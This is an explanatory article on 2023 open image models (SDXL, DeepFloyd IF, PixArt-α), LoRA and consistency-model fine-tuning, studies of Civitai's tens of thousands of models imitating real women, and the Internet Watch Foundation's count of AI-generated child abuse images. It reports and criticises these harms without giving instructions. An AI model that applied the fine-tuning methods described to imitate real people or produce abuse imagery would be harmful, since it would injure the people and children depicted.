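# Open image generation models in 2023: SDXL, LoRA fine-tuning and the reports on child sexual abuse material

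## From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to SDXL, DeepFloyd IF and PixArt-α

An open image model turns written descriptions into pictures, and anyone can download its weights (the numbers set during training) and run it on their own computer. The best known is Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022 by a university group in Munich, the company Runway and London-based Stability AI. Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E, the main closed services of the time, kept their weights on company servers, where the companies could refuse requests or ban users. The developer of an open model gives up that control by releasing the weights.

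Open image models improved greatly during 2023, and their users learned to adapt them cheaply, but evidence of serious harm also emerged. In October the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that works to remove child sexual abuse material online, published a count of AI-generated abuse images on one forum. In December the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding links to known abuse material in LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion image links with captions, from which Stability AI had drawn training data. Understanding both findings requires knowing how these models work and what data their developers trained them on.

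### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. To train one, developers take captioned images, add random noise to each, from a faint grain to enough to hide the picture completely, and train a neural network to predict the clean image from the noisy one. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) write the quantity that training minimises as λ(σ) · ‖D(x₀ + n; σ, c) − x₀‖², where x₀ is the clean image, n the noise, σ the strength of the noise, c the caption and D the network. This is the squared error of the network's prediction, multiplied by a weight λ. They set λ to 1/σ², so errors count for more when the noise is faint.

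To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, computes the network's estimate of a clean image, moves part of the way towards it and repeats at the next lower noise level. The first estimate is blurry because almost any picture could lie under that much noise. Later estimates are more detailed because the input is less noisy.

Doing all this pixel by pixel takes a lot of computation, so Stable Diffusion uses latent diffusion instead. A separate pair of networks, the autoencoder, compresses an image into a small grid of numbers (the latent) and turns such a grid back into pixels. The diffusion network works only on the latent. According to the copy of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 model card on Microsoft Azure, the encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and stores four numbers per cell. This reduces a 1024×1024 colour image from 1024 × 1024 × 3 = 3,145,728 values to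 128 × 128 × 4 = 65,536, which is 48 times fewer. Attention layers compare every position with every other, so 64 times fewer positions means about 4,000 times fewer comparisons. Some fine detail is lost because four numbers have to represent the 192 values of each 8×8 patch, and the decoder fills in the rest from what it learned in training.

A text encoder is a network that turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Cross-attention layers in the diffusion network then let each region of the picture use the words relevant to it.

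On its own this steers the picture rather loosely, so most models add classifier-free guidance. During training the developers blank out the caption now and then, about one time in ten, and the same network thereby learns to guess without a prompt too. At generation the program computes both guesses and exaggerates the difference:

guided guess = (1 + w) × guess with prompt − w × guess without prompt

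If the guess for one spot is a brightness of 0.6 with the prompt and 0.5 without it, w = 2 gives 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.8. A higher w makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. Computing both guesses also takes more time, since the network has to run twice at every step.

### Open models in January 2023

In January 2023, the choice of a general-purpose open model was in practice between Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022, and 2.1, released in December. Both used a UNet as their diffusion network, with 860 million parameters in 1.5 and 865 million in 2.1. A UNet is a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages, enlarges it again, and passes detail between the matching stages. Version 2 could generate images at 768×768 pixels and had a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, which the German non-profit LAION had trained with Stability AI's support.

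People argued about the training data. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a subset of LAION-5B chosen for aesthetic quality, from which the company removed adult content using LAION's detector. The model card gives the cut-off as a "p_unsafe" score of 0.1 and calls it conservative. At that setting the filter can remove images that the detector rates as probably harmless, and it removed a great many harmless pictures of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), published two weeks later, credits the filtered data with better architecture, interiors and landscapes, but concedes that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". For 2.1 the company loosened the filter, while still aiming to exclude adult content, and trained the 2.0 model further on the larger dataset.

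Users had other complaints. Fortune (2022) reported that version 2 made celebrities and adult content harder to generate. Prompts that named a living artist stopped working, and many users concluded that Stability AI had removed those artists from the training data. The Decoder reported that the company had not singled them out. The likelier cause is the new text encoder, which had learned different associations between names and pictures.

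According to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, gave the critics two answers. The first was that nobody could explain why a company should publish a model whose training data held both adult content and images of children. This is a serious argument, because image models can combine things that appeared separately in their training data. The second was that users who wanted adult content could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. This considerably weakens the first answer, because filtering the training data only limits what the model can do at release, and users can train a model with open weights further.

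### SDXL

Stability AI released SDXL in July 2023. It is still a latent diffusion model with a UNet, but the UNet has 2.6 billion parameters, three times as many as in 2.1. Most of the new parameters are in attention blocks. Podell and colleagues put none of these blocks at the finest level of the UNet, two at the next and ten at the coarsest, where attention takes less compute because the grid is smallest. They removed a fourth, still coarser level. SDXL encodes the prompt with two text encoders, the CLIP model from 1.5 and a much larger OpenCLIP model, and concatenates their outputs. Together, the encoders have 817 million parameters, almost as many as the whole UNet of the older versions.

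The cleverer changes concern the training images. A latent diffusion model needs images of some minimum size, and training for Stable Diffusion 1.5 discarded everything below 512 pixels. Even a limit of 256 pixels would have excluded 39% of SDXL's data. Enlarging the small images instead teaches the model to make blurry pictures. Podell and colleagues kept the small images and gave the network each image's original height and width as an extra input. The network learns to associate low resolution with small sizes, so a user who requests a large size at generation gets a sharp picture.

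They tested the idea on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). This automatic measure runs real and generated images through an image-recognition network and compares the statistics of the outputs; lower is better. A model trained only on the 70,000 large images scored 43.84. Models trained on all the images scored 39.76 without the size input and 36.53 with it. So a bit more than half of the gain came from keeping the smaller images, and the rest from adding the size input.

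SDXL handles cropping in the same way. Training software processes images in batches of equal shape, so it crops the longer side at a random place. Earlier versions learned from these cropped images to draw cats with the tops of their heads missing. SDXL receives the coordinates of the crop as another input, and at generation the program sets them to zero to indicate that nothing was cut off.

The team first trained SDXL for 600,000 steps on 256-pixel images, with 2,048 images per step, then for 200,000 steps at 512 pixels. In the last stage, they grouped images by shape, from 512×2048 to 2048×512, each with roughly as many pixels as a 1024×1024 square, so that SDXL could generate portrait and landscape images. They also retrained the autoencoder from scratch with larger batches, and it reproduces images slightly more faithfully than the earlier ones.

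The optional refiner is a second latent diffusion model, specialized for the lowest fifth of the noise levels, where only detail remains to be determined. The program adds a little noise to SDXL's finished latent and the refiner removes it, which improves faces and busy backgrounds. The user has to fit two large models into memory, which Podell and colleagues list among the things to fix.

#### The user studies and the FID result

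In the main test, people saw pictures from four models and chose a favourite. SDXL with the refiner received 48.44% of the choices, SDXL alone 36.93%, Stable Diffusion 1.5 7.91% and 2.1 6.71%. The two forms of SDXL together received about 85%, a margin that objections to the method are unlikely to overturn. Version 2.1 came last, slightly behind 1.5, the model it was meant to replace. That gap is too small to support a conclusion, but it is consistent with the complaints of the previous winter.

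The result against Midjourney v5.1 was much closer. Paid raters on an Amazon labelling service judged which system's pictures followed the prompt better, and they preferred SDXL (in its 0.9 preview version) in 54.9% of 17,153 comparisons. That margin would be too large to put down to chance if the votes were independent, but they were not quite independent because the test used only five prompts from each category of a public test set. The raters were also judging how well the pictures followed the prompt, while Midjourney's reputation rested more on how its pictures looked. It is safest to conclude that an open model had drawn about level with a leading closed one at following instructions.

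SDXL had the worst FID of the three Stable Diffusion versions, but Podell and colleagues conclude that the measure is flawed. They computed it on 10,000 captions from COCO, a set of everyday photographs. A low score means that the generated pictures, as a group, resemble COCO's photographs, and a model that lights and composes its pictures better than the average snapshot will resemble them less. They cite an earlier finding by Kirstain and colleagues that FID on COCO falls as pictures get uglier. Podell and colleagues still accept FID on ImageNet, because the recognition network it uses was trained on ImageNet.

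Stability AI discarded FID, the one test that SDXL failed, and ran the user studies itself, so its claims deserve some suspicion. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* provides an outside check. It ranks models by blind votes between pairs of pictures and converts the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. In late September 2026, it rated SDXL at 677, version 2.1 at 548 and version 1.5 at 455. On the usual Elo formula, SDXL would beat 2.1 about two times in three. This supports the human raters over FID, although SDXL's lead is smaller than in Stability AI's own study, and 2.1 ranks ahead of 1.5.

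SDXL still had trouble rendering hands and long passages of text. It also mixed up attributes, so a prompt for a penguin with a blue hat and red gloves produced one with a red hat and blue gloves.

In the SDXL paper, Podell and colleagues criticise closed models because outsiders cannot assess their biases. They publish SDXL's code and weights, but they disclose only the distribution of its training images' heights and widths and otherwise call the dataset "internal". The Stanford researchers examined LAION-5B that autumn, but nobody outside the company could do the same for SDXL's training data.

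### DeepFloyd IF and PixArt-α

Two other open models of 2023 dropped parts of the design that SDXL had kept. DeepFloyd IF, which a lab inside Stability AI released in April, generates pixels directly instead of working in a latent space. According to Stability AI's announcement, a first diffusion model draws a 64×64 picture, a second enlarges it to 256×256 and a third to 1024×1024. Like a latent, the small first picture reduces the computation needed to compose the scene. In colour it has 12,288 values, about a fifth of what SDXL's latent holds. The largest version of the first stage has 4.3 billion parameters. The lab held back the third stage at first and suggested using Stable Diffusion's upscaler instead.

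IF's text encoder is T5-XXL, a large language model from Google trained only on text. CLIP learns to match captions to pictures, which it can often do without regard to word order and grammar, whereas a language model has to take both into account. DeepFloyd IF could put legible words on a sign and keep several objects in their places, which most earlier models could not do. Stability AI advertised its FID of 6.66 on COCO, a measure that the company's SDXL team dismissed three months later.

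Stability AI's *DeepFloyd LICENSE AGREEMENT* permits use of DeepFloyd IF "solely for your non-commercial research purposes" and forbids users to remove protections. Anyone who clicked to accept the licence could download the weights. According to the model card, the model was trained on 1.2 billion image–text pairs, mostly from LAION-5B after filtering, and needs 14 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming graphics card can provide.

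PixArt-α, from Huawei and three universities in October 2023, kept Stable Diffusion's latent space by reusing its autoencoder unchanged, but replaced the UNet with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. The SDXL team had briefly tried transformers and "found no immediate benefit". In *PixArt-α*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) mainly wanted to make training cheaper, and they tried to do so in three ways.

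PixArt-α started from a transformer already trained to draw ImageNet's object categories, so it did not have to learn what natural images look like from scratch. It then learned to follow text, and finally to make attractive high-resolution pictures. In the original transformer, the layers that adjust each block to the noise level and the object category took up 27% of the parameters. PixArt-α reduces this by computing the adjustments once and sharing them among all blocks. The whole network has 0.6 billion parameters.

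The largest change was probably in the captions. LAION's captions come from the web, often from shopping sites, and mention an average of 6.4 nouns per image. Chen and colleagues used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to write detailed captions for a different image collection, with an average of 29.3 nouns. PixArt-α could therefore learn more from each image, and 25 million were enough to train it, compared with about 2 billion for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

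The final version of *PixArt-α* puts training at about 675 GPU-days on Nvidia's A100 chip, or $26,000, compared with 6,250 GPU-days and $320,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. These figures are estimates, since the team trained on older chips and converted the time to A100 days, and an earlier draft gave 753 GPU-days and $28,400. They also exclude the cost of components that others had already trained, such as the T5 text encoder and the autoencoder, and part of the last-stage training data came from JourneyDB, a collection of images generated by Midjourney. Even after a large correction, the roughly tenfold saving would still be substantial. By 2023 a small laboratory could afford to train a competitive image model nearly from scratch, and any policy that relied on there being only a handful of developers had to take that into account.

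### The open models of late 2026

SDXL ranked 161st of 165 models on Artificial Analysis's list in late September 2026. The best open models were Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 with a score of 1035, Ideogram 4.0 with 1011 and FLUX.2 [dev], from the German company Black Forest Labs, with 1000. OpenAI's best closed model, GPT Image 2, released in April, scored 1195. That is 160 points more than Qwen-Image-2.1, enough to win about seven comparisons in ten. The votes do not support Ideogram's claim in its June press release that version 4.0 "closes that gap" between open and closed models.

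Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (October 2026) presents a newer open model with 5.6 billion parameters. The model generates images at 4K resolution and ranks first among open models in the company's own tests, which warrant the same caution as Stability AI's did in 2023.

The top-ranked models no longer use a UNet. They use a transformer, as PixArt-α did, but a larger one. The original Qwen-Image has 20 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's model card, and FLUX.2 has 32 billion, according to a University of Virginia guide. Ideogram's model processes words and image patches as one sequence through the same 34 layers, with no separate cross-attention, according to a description by its developers that codekk reproduces.

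Newer models have also dropped CLIP, as DeepFloyd IF and PixArt-α did earlier. FLUX.2 processes prompts with the language model Mistral Small. Ideogram 4 uses Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both text and images, and so does Qwen-Image-2.0, the closed predecessor of 2.1, as The Decoder reports.

Stable Diffusion's own contribution, the compressed latent, has lasted best. The main exception is HiDream-O1-Image, an open model from May 2026 that works directly on pixels. According to The AI Bench, it needs neither an autoencoder nor a separate text encoder. It scored a respectable 979 in the September ranking. But *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training on pixels from the start converges much more slowly than training on latents, so most developers have good reason to keep using latents.

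Some models have dropped guidance, but not all. Hugging Face's *Ideogram 4* documentation recommends a strong setting for most of the 48 steps and a weaker one for the last three. According to *UniEvo-VL* (2026), Qwen-Image-2.1 doesn't use guidance, which saves the second run of the network. There is also an alternative to diffusion again. In November, Nvidia published the weights of an image model that builds a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. Its licence allows only non-commercial research and evaluation, much as DeepFloyd IF's did, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (2026).

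According to *i1* (2026), developers of the leading open-weight models also still do not disclose their training data, and fully open models, which have public data and code as well as weights, are well below them in quality. The developers of i1 ran more than 300 controlled experiments, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on public datasets alone to give researchers a model they can inspect from end to end.

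## LoRA, faster sampling and the Civitai model library

Anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion could fine-tune it, but ordinary fine-tuning changes every parameter. For SDXL's UNet, this means training 2.6 billion parameters and saving about five gigabytes for each new style, at two bytes per parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by storing the change as a small separate file. In 2023, consistency distillation cut the number of denoising steps from dozens to about four. Users shared files made with these techniques on Civitai, a website that also came to host tens of thousands of models made to imitate real people.

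### Low-rank adaptation

The weights of a neural network are mostly large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, W, as it is and trains an addition to it:

W' = W + BA

If W is a d×k matrix, then B is d×r and A is r×k, where the rank r is a small number that the user chooses. Their product, BA, has the same shape as W. A 1280×1280 matrix has 1,638,400 values. At rank 8, B and A have 10,240 values each, or 20,480 together, which is 1.25% of the original. BA can still alter every value in W, but only in a restricted way, because A condenses the layer's 1,280 inputs into eight numbers and B turns those eight numbers into 1,280 corrections to the output.

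The method was developed for language models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that adapting a trained model changes it in only a few independent directions, so a low-rank addition would lose little. They start training with the matrix B at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. On eight language-understanding tasks, a LoRA with 0.3 million trained parameters averaged 87.2, against 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million of the model's parameters.

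The savings grow with the size of the model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, mainly because the training software no longer kept running statistics for the frozen weights. The file for each adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA doesn't slow the finished model, because a user can add BA to W once and then run the model as usual.

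Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Text-to-Image Customization*, credit Simo Ryu with adapting LoRA to Stable Diffusion in 2022. Hu and colleagues had changed only the attention layers, but a UNet also relies heavily on convolutional layers, so Yeh and colleagues extended the method to those. They also suspected that a low rank limits the model when the new images are numerous or very unlike the original training data. One of their variants multiplies two low-rank matrices element by element, and can reach rank 64 with the same number of trained values as an ordinary LoRA of rank 16.

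LoRA files suit sharing because they are small and because they are additions. Everyone downloads the base model once, and after that a new art style costs only a small download. A user who has one LoRA for watercolour and another for woodcuts can add both to the same model and give each its own strength:

W' = W + 0.7 × (watercolour BA) + 0.3 × (woodcut BA)

LoRAs can be combined without further training, although two styles trained separately may not go well together. A LoRA also works on other fine-tuned versions of its base model, as long as the matrices have the same shapes.

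### Consistency models

LoRA reduced the computing needed to adapt models, but generating a picture still took dozens of runs of a large network, because the early estimates are so blurry. A sampler that adds no randomness follows a fixed path from a given sample of noise to one particular picture. Song, Dhariwal and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Models*, trained a network to jump straight to the end of that path.

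If x_t and x_s are two points on one path, at noise levels t and s, the network f has to satisfy

f(x_t, t) = f(x_s, s)

A network that always output a blank image would satisfy this condition too, so Song and colleagues also require the network to return its input unchanged at the lowest noise level.

Training f from an existing diffusion model starts with adding noise to a training image and using the diffusion model to take one small step back along the path, which gives two neighbouring points. Training then adjusts f so that its output at the noisier point matches the output of a slowly updated copy of f at the cleaner one. The second condition fixes the output at the clean end, and training extends it to progressively noisier points. The network can then turn pure noise into a picture in a single run. For a better picture, the program adds some noise to the result and runs the network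 again.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, Song and colleagues reached an FID of 3.55 in one step and 2.93 in two. EDM, a leading diffusion model, scored 2.04 with 35 runs of the network, and an older diffusion model scored 2.20 with 2,000. The loss in quality was larger on 256-pixel pictures of bedrooms, where one step gave 7.80 and two gave 5.22, compared with 3.57 for EDM in 79 runs. FID is a fairer measure here than it was for SDXL, because the models in each comparison are trained to reproduce the same collection of photographs. Sampling in one step therefore reduced quality, though a second step recovered much of the loss.

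### Latent consistency models

The first consistency models made small pictures without prompts. In October 2023, *Latent Consistency Models* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to Stable Diffusion's compressed latents. Guidance normally requires running the network twice at every step. The paper's network takes the guidance strength as an extra input and is trained to predict the guided result directly, so it needs only one run per step.

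Stable Diffusion's 1,000 noise levels were another obstacle. Neighbouring levels are so similar that the network's two outputs hardly differ, so it learns very slowly from comparing them. Luo and colleagues instead compared points 20 levels apart. Much larger gaps would have saved more time, but the diffusion model's own step along the path becomes inaccurate over such distances.

They report that converting a Stable Diffusion model takes 4,000 training steps, or about 32 hours on one A100 chip. They cite an estimate of at least 45 days for the earlier two-stage method, roughly 34 times as long. At the price per GPU-day implied by PixArt-α's budget, 32 hours would cost about $50.

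The quality figures below are for 512-pixel pictures. DPM-Solver++ is a fast conventional sampler that needs no extra training. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better.

| Steps | FID, latent consistency | FID, DPM-Solver++ | CLIP score, latent consistency | CLIP score, DPM-Solver++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.36 | 185.78 | 24.14 | 6.35 |
| 2 | 13.31 | 72.81 | 27.83 | 15.10 |
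| 4 | 11.10 | 18.43 | 28.69 | 26.64 |
| 8 | 11.84 | 12.20 | 28.84 | 29.55 |

The advantage of latent-consistency sampling is very large at one and two steps but nearly disappears by eight, where the conventional sampler matches prompts slightly better. With guidance, however, eight conventional steps take 16 runs of the network, while four latent-consistency steps take four. Images made in a single step are still much worse, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge.

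Luo and colleagues obtained these figures by training for 100,000 steps, 25 times as many as in the 32-hour run. They found that training for four-step generation converges within about 2,000 steps, so the 32-hour figure is credible, but the table does not show the image quality after that shorter run. Their comparison with the earlier two-stage method is weaker still, because they had to rebuild that method and trained it on much smaller batches than its inventors had used.

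Going from four steps to eight made the FID slightly worse. A theoretical result in *Align Your Flow* (2025) offers a likely explanation. The paper analyzes a simple case in which the data follow a bell curve and concludes that consistency models are flawed as multi-step generators. Each extra step adds fresh noise and then repeats the network's small errors. According to *Duality Models* (2026), newer methods also give the network a target noise level, so that it can learn shorter jumps along the path as well.

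### A speed-up in a LoRA file

Converting a model took little computing, but Stable Diffusion already had a great many fine-tuned versions, and each would have needed its own conversion. In *LCM-LoRA* (November 2023), Luo, Tan and colleagues avoided this by training the conversion itself as a LoRA, which could be added to the fine-tuned versions. The LoRA for SDXL has 197 million parameters, compared with 3.5 billion in the full model with its text encoders and autoencoder, and the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 67.5 million.

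The speed-up is then one more addition to the weights. Luo and colleagues combined it with LoRAs for particular painting styles, at a strength of 0.8 for the style and 1.0 for the speed-up, and generated 1024-pixel pictures in a few steps without further training. This is rather surprising, since the two files were trained separately. However, the evidence is thinner than for the earlier paper. It consists of sample pictures, with no FID or CLIP scores and no user study, so it remains unclear how much quality a typical combination loses.

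Employees of Hugging Face, which runs the largest library of open models, worked on LCM-LoRA and built it into the company's widely used Diffusers software. People who already had fine-tuned models could then generate pictures several times faster by downloading one file.

### Civitai

Civitai opened in November 2022 as a site for sharing image models. It hosts complete fine-tuned models, known as checkpoints, as well as LoRAs and other adapters that work only with a checkpoint. Users also post the pictures they make, often with the models and settings they used. Andreessen Horowitz, a large American venture capital firm, invested in the company.

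The library grew quickly. Yeh and colleagues wrote that a single website, which they did not name, often received thousands of new models within a week. By January 2025, Civitai had 9,948 checkpoints and 221,304 adapters, according to Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). Much of this was fan art, and about 30% of the models had the tag "anime".

Creators gained an audience, and the most popular checkpoint had over 1.5 million downloads. They could also receive tips in Buzz, a site currency that cost a dollar per thousand. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) counted almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips for models of real people, worth roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model. Recognition was probably a stronger incentive than money. Civitai had a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, which Wagner and Cetinic criticise for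 making the practice of making such models seem normal.

### Two studies of models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's public API to collect every model tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded a total of 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Four-fifths were also tagged "LoRA". The "Celebrity" tag was used loosely, since more than 1,000 of the models had tags pointing to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

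A small group of creators uploaded many of the models. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the 2,804 accounts had uploaded only one each. Banning a few accounts would therefore have removed a noticeable share of the models, though people could have opened new accounts.

The finding that 96% of the models depict women comes from a smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names (Flux is a model family Black Forest Labs launched in August 2024). They dropped rarely downloaded models and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, using names and descriptions. About 2,080 of these imitated identifiable people, 96% of whom appeared to be women. The 34,439 models in the larger collection were not labelled by hand in this way, but a check of the 100 most downloaded found 97 of women, one of a man and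 two of mixed groups. The proportion for the whole collection is probably similar.

In the hand-labelled sample, 18% of the models on Civitai and 4% of those on Hugging Face were of real people. The true difference may be smaller, because Hawkins and colleagues examined only LoRAs on Civitai but all kinds of variants on Hugging Face, and most models of real people are LoRAs.

New uploads jumped in August 2024 and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then 44% of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai imitated real people. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to Flux's better pictures and to its transformer design, which they think makes LoRA training easier. Better pictures are a plausible cause, but the transformer explanation is doubtful because LoRA had worked on Stable Diffusion's UNet since 2022.

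Wagner and Cetinic collected data on 40.6 million images and 231,252 models from Civitai. Using the site's "person of interest" flag, they found 33,804 models of real people, or 15.27% of all adapters. This is within 2% of the count by Hawkins and colleagues, although the two teams relied on different labels. After they removed fictional characters, groups and uncertain cases, and merged models of the same person, 16,078 names remained. They had a language model guess each person's profession, and the most common answer was actor, with adult performer second among women.

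They also tracked Civitai's image ratings. The share of newly posted images rated above the mildest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That 80% includes images that aren't pornographic, since the second-mildest rating covers revealing clothes and violence. Automatic classifiers also rate pictures of women as explicit too often, as Wagner and Cetinic point out, and women outnumbered men six to one in a sample of about 40,000 images.

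Their most worrying result comes from the training captions, which were still readable in about 11,000 of the 40,000 most downloaded files. About half of these files had at least one sexual tag, and roughly 5.6% contained terms for sexualised depictions of children. Software wrote many of the captions, often with a vocabulary from an anime website, so a tag is weak evidence of what a training picture showed and even weaker evidence of what people later generated. Still, the figure is high enough to justify inspecting the files.

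#### What metadata can show

Counts of models and tags are good evidence of supply, but download counts are weaker evidence of demand, because one person may download many models, or the same model repeatedly, and never use them. Neither study had data on what people generated on their own computers, where one downloaded file can produce any number of pictures.

Sexual use is particularly hard to measure. Only 46 of the 34,439 celebrity models were tagged "nsfw" (not safe for work), but almost 5,000 were tagged "sexy". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so creators had good reason to avoid the "nsfw" tag. The ban also makes the images posted on the site an unreliable measure of sexual use. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures with the models, on ethical grounds, so they could not test what the models produce. They also missed all models that people trained at home or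 exchanged privately. The studies show that the means of making fake images of thousands of women were free to download, but not how many such images were made or how many women were harmed.

### Civitai's rules on real people

Hawkins and colleagues quote Civitai's policy, which said that "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context is strictly prohibited" and that everyone has a right to their own likeness. The prohibition covered only what appeared on Civitai, such as the sample pictures beside a model, so a model of a real person with harmless sample pictures broke no rule, whatever users did with it off the site. People could ask Civitai to remove models of themselves, but they first had to discover them.

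Hugging Face had a stricter written policy, which banned content published without the consent of the people represented. Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 models there that imitated real people, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent.

Civitai treated children differently, banning photorealistic depictions of minors. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them. The company had signed up to safety principles from Thorn, an American child-protection non-profit. It reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI CSAM and was removing about five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues take this as evidence that active enforcement works. It probably does to some extent, but the figures are the company's own and cannot show how many models it missed.

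After complaints had not worked, pressure from Mastercard and Visa led Civitai in spring 2025 to remove the "celebrity" tag from some models and stop showing pictures of real people or children among pornographic ones. Wagner and Cetinic noted that all the models of real people were still available. Removing the tag made them harder to find, and also harder to count, because Hawkins and colleagues had used the tag to count them.

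In May 2025 Civitai lost its card-payment processor and then banned all models and images of real people, saying that prospective payment partners required it. The ban could not remove copies that users had already downloaded. In July the site blocked visitors from the United Kingdom rather than comply with the Online Safety Act, the British law on harmful online content.

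## The Internet Watch Foundation report of October 2023

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counted only pictures that people had posted, whereas the studies of Civitai counted models. Technology companies, the government and public donors fund the IWF. Its analysts check the public's reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and also search for it themselves. They leave peer-to-peer networks, encrypted chats and most paywalled content to the police.

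The IWF received its first reports of AI-generated CSAM (AI CSAM) in 2023. It published *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) on 25 October, timed to come out a week before the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Its first recommendation was that the government raise AI CSAM at the summit. The IWF also observed that much of the debate about AI concerned hypothetical dangers such as superintelligence, while people were already sharing AI CSAM.

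### The count

The study covers one dark web forum, where members posted 20,254 AI-generated images in September 2023. The IWF set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal. Twelve analysts assessed the other 11,108 in a combined 87.5 hours, or about 28 seconds per image.

| | Images | Share of those assessed | Share of all AI images posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed | 11,108 | 100% | 55% |
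| Criminal, realistic | 2,562 | 23% | 13% |
| Criminal, non-photographic | 416 | 4% | 2% |
| All criminal | 2,978 | 27% | 15% |

The 27% would have been higher, with the same number of criminal images, if the IWF had set aside more of the legal ones in its first sorting. The 15% therefore better describes the AI images on the forum. Both figures are shares of AI images only, which made up a small part of the material on such sites. More than half of the 8,130 images that analysts assessed and did not find criminal depicted children but fell short of the threshold for IWF action.

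The IWF states three limits to its findings: it surveyed a single forum, the forum's members preferred pictures of girls and less severe material, and a few regular posters supplied large batches of the images. The last probably matters most, because the monthly total could have changed greatly if one or two people had stopped posting. It also makes the count a poor measure of the number of offenders.

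Girls appeared in 99.6% of the realistic criminal images, which might have reflected only this forum's preferences. However, the figure was 97% for all the criminal AI images the IWF assessed in 2025, so the finding probably holds more widely. The IWF also concluded that AI material was similar in severity to other material, because about 56% of the realistic images fell into the least serious of three legal categories, close to the 54% in its 2022 statistics for the internet as a whole. This conclusion is less reliable because the forum favoured milder material.

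In its press release, *‘Worst nightmares’ come true as predators are able to make thousands* (2023), the IWF warned that the material "threatens to overwhelm the internet". The full report is more careful and says it was too early to know whether generative AI would bring a step change. The data covered one month on one forum, which is not enough to show a trend.

### Images, reports and web pages

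In all of 2023 the IWF acted on 51 reports of AI CSAM, 42 of which concerned realistic images. That figure excludes the forum study and is not directly comparable with the study's 2,978, which counts images rather than reports. A report usually concerns one web address, and the page there may hold a single image or thousands.

The number of files per page or report also varies. The Japan Times reported that in the first half of 2025 the IWF recorded 210 web pages with AI-generated material, which held 1,286 videos, or about six per page. For the full year it recorded 491 reports containing 8,029 images and videos, about 16 per report. Comparing the 2,978 images of 2023 with the 491 reports of 2025 would therefore wrongly suggest that the problem had shrunk by five-sixths. The number of images also doesn't show how many children they depict, because some people generate large sets of the same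 child.

The two figures for 2023 were also collected differently. Members of the public report what they happen to come across, and few of them visit dark-web forums, so their reports understate how much material existed. The forum count cannot be scaled up to the whole internet, because analysts looked where they expected to find the material.

### The two laws, and what they left out

British law already covered the images. The Protection of Children Act 1978, as amended in 1994, applies to indecent photographs of children and to "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs however they were made. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 bans possession of "prohibited images" of children, a category for drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic pictures. Both laws apply even if no real child was involved. About 86% of the criminal images on the forum were realistic enough to come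 under the 1978 Act.

Which of the two laws applies depends on whether an assessor thinks a picture looks like a photograph. Some analysts found AI images slower to grade than ordinary CSAM and asked colleagues for second opinions. The IWF considered whether Parliament should merge the laws, but thought this would replace one set of difficulties with another. It also noted that British courts had yet to decide whether an offender should get a shorter sentence when the images were synthetic.

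The larger gaps concerned the tools. A 2015 law banned possession of manuals on abusing children, but its definition of abuse left out pseudo-photographs, so a guide to generating them was legal. It was also legal to possess a model fine-tuned on abuse images. The IWF thought a ban on such models would be hard to write, because making one might count only as preparation for a crime and a prosecutor would have to prove what was in its training data. It could think of no legitimate use for these models, but it took no position on whether Parliament should ban them.

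### Whether synthetic images hurt anyone

The IWF says that many of these images involve real children, which is its best reply to the argument that no child takes part in making them. Someone can fine-tune a model on pictures of a known victim to generate new abuse images of that person, or alter an ordinary photograph of a child from social media. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (May 2026) cited a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. The claim that nobody is hurt is false for images of real children. The IWF's case would have been much stronger if it had said how many of the 2,978 images depicted real children.

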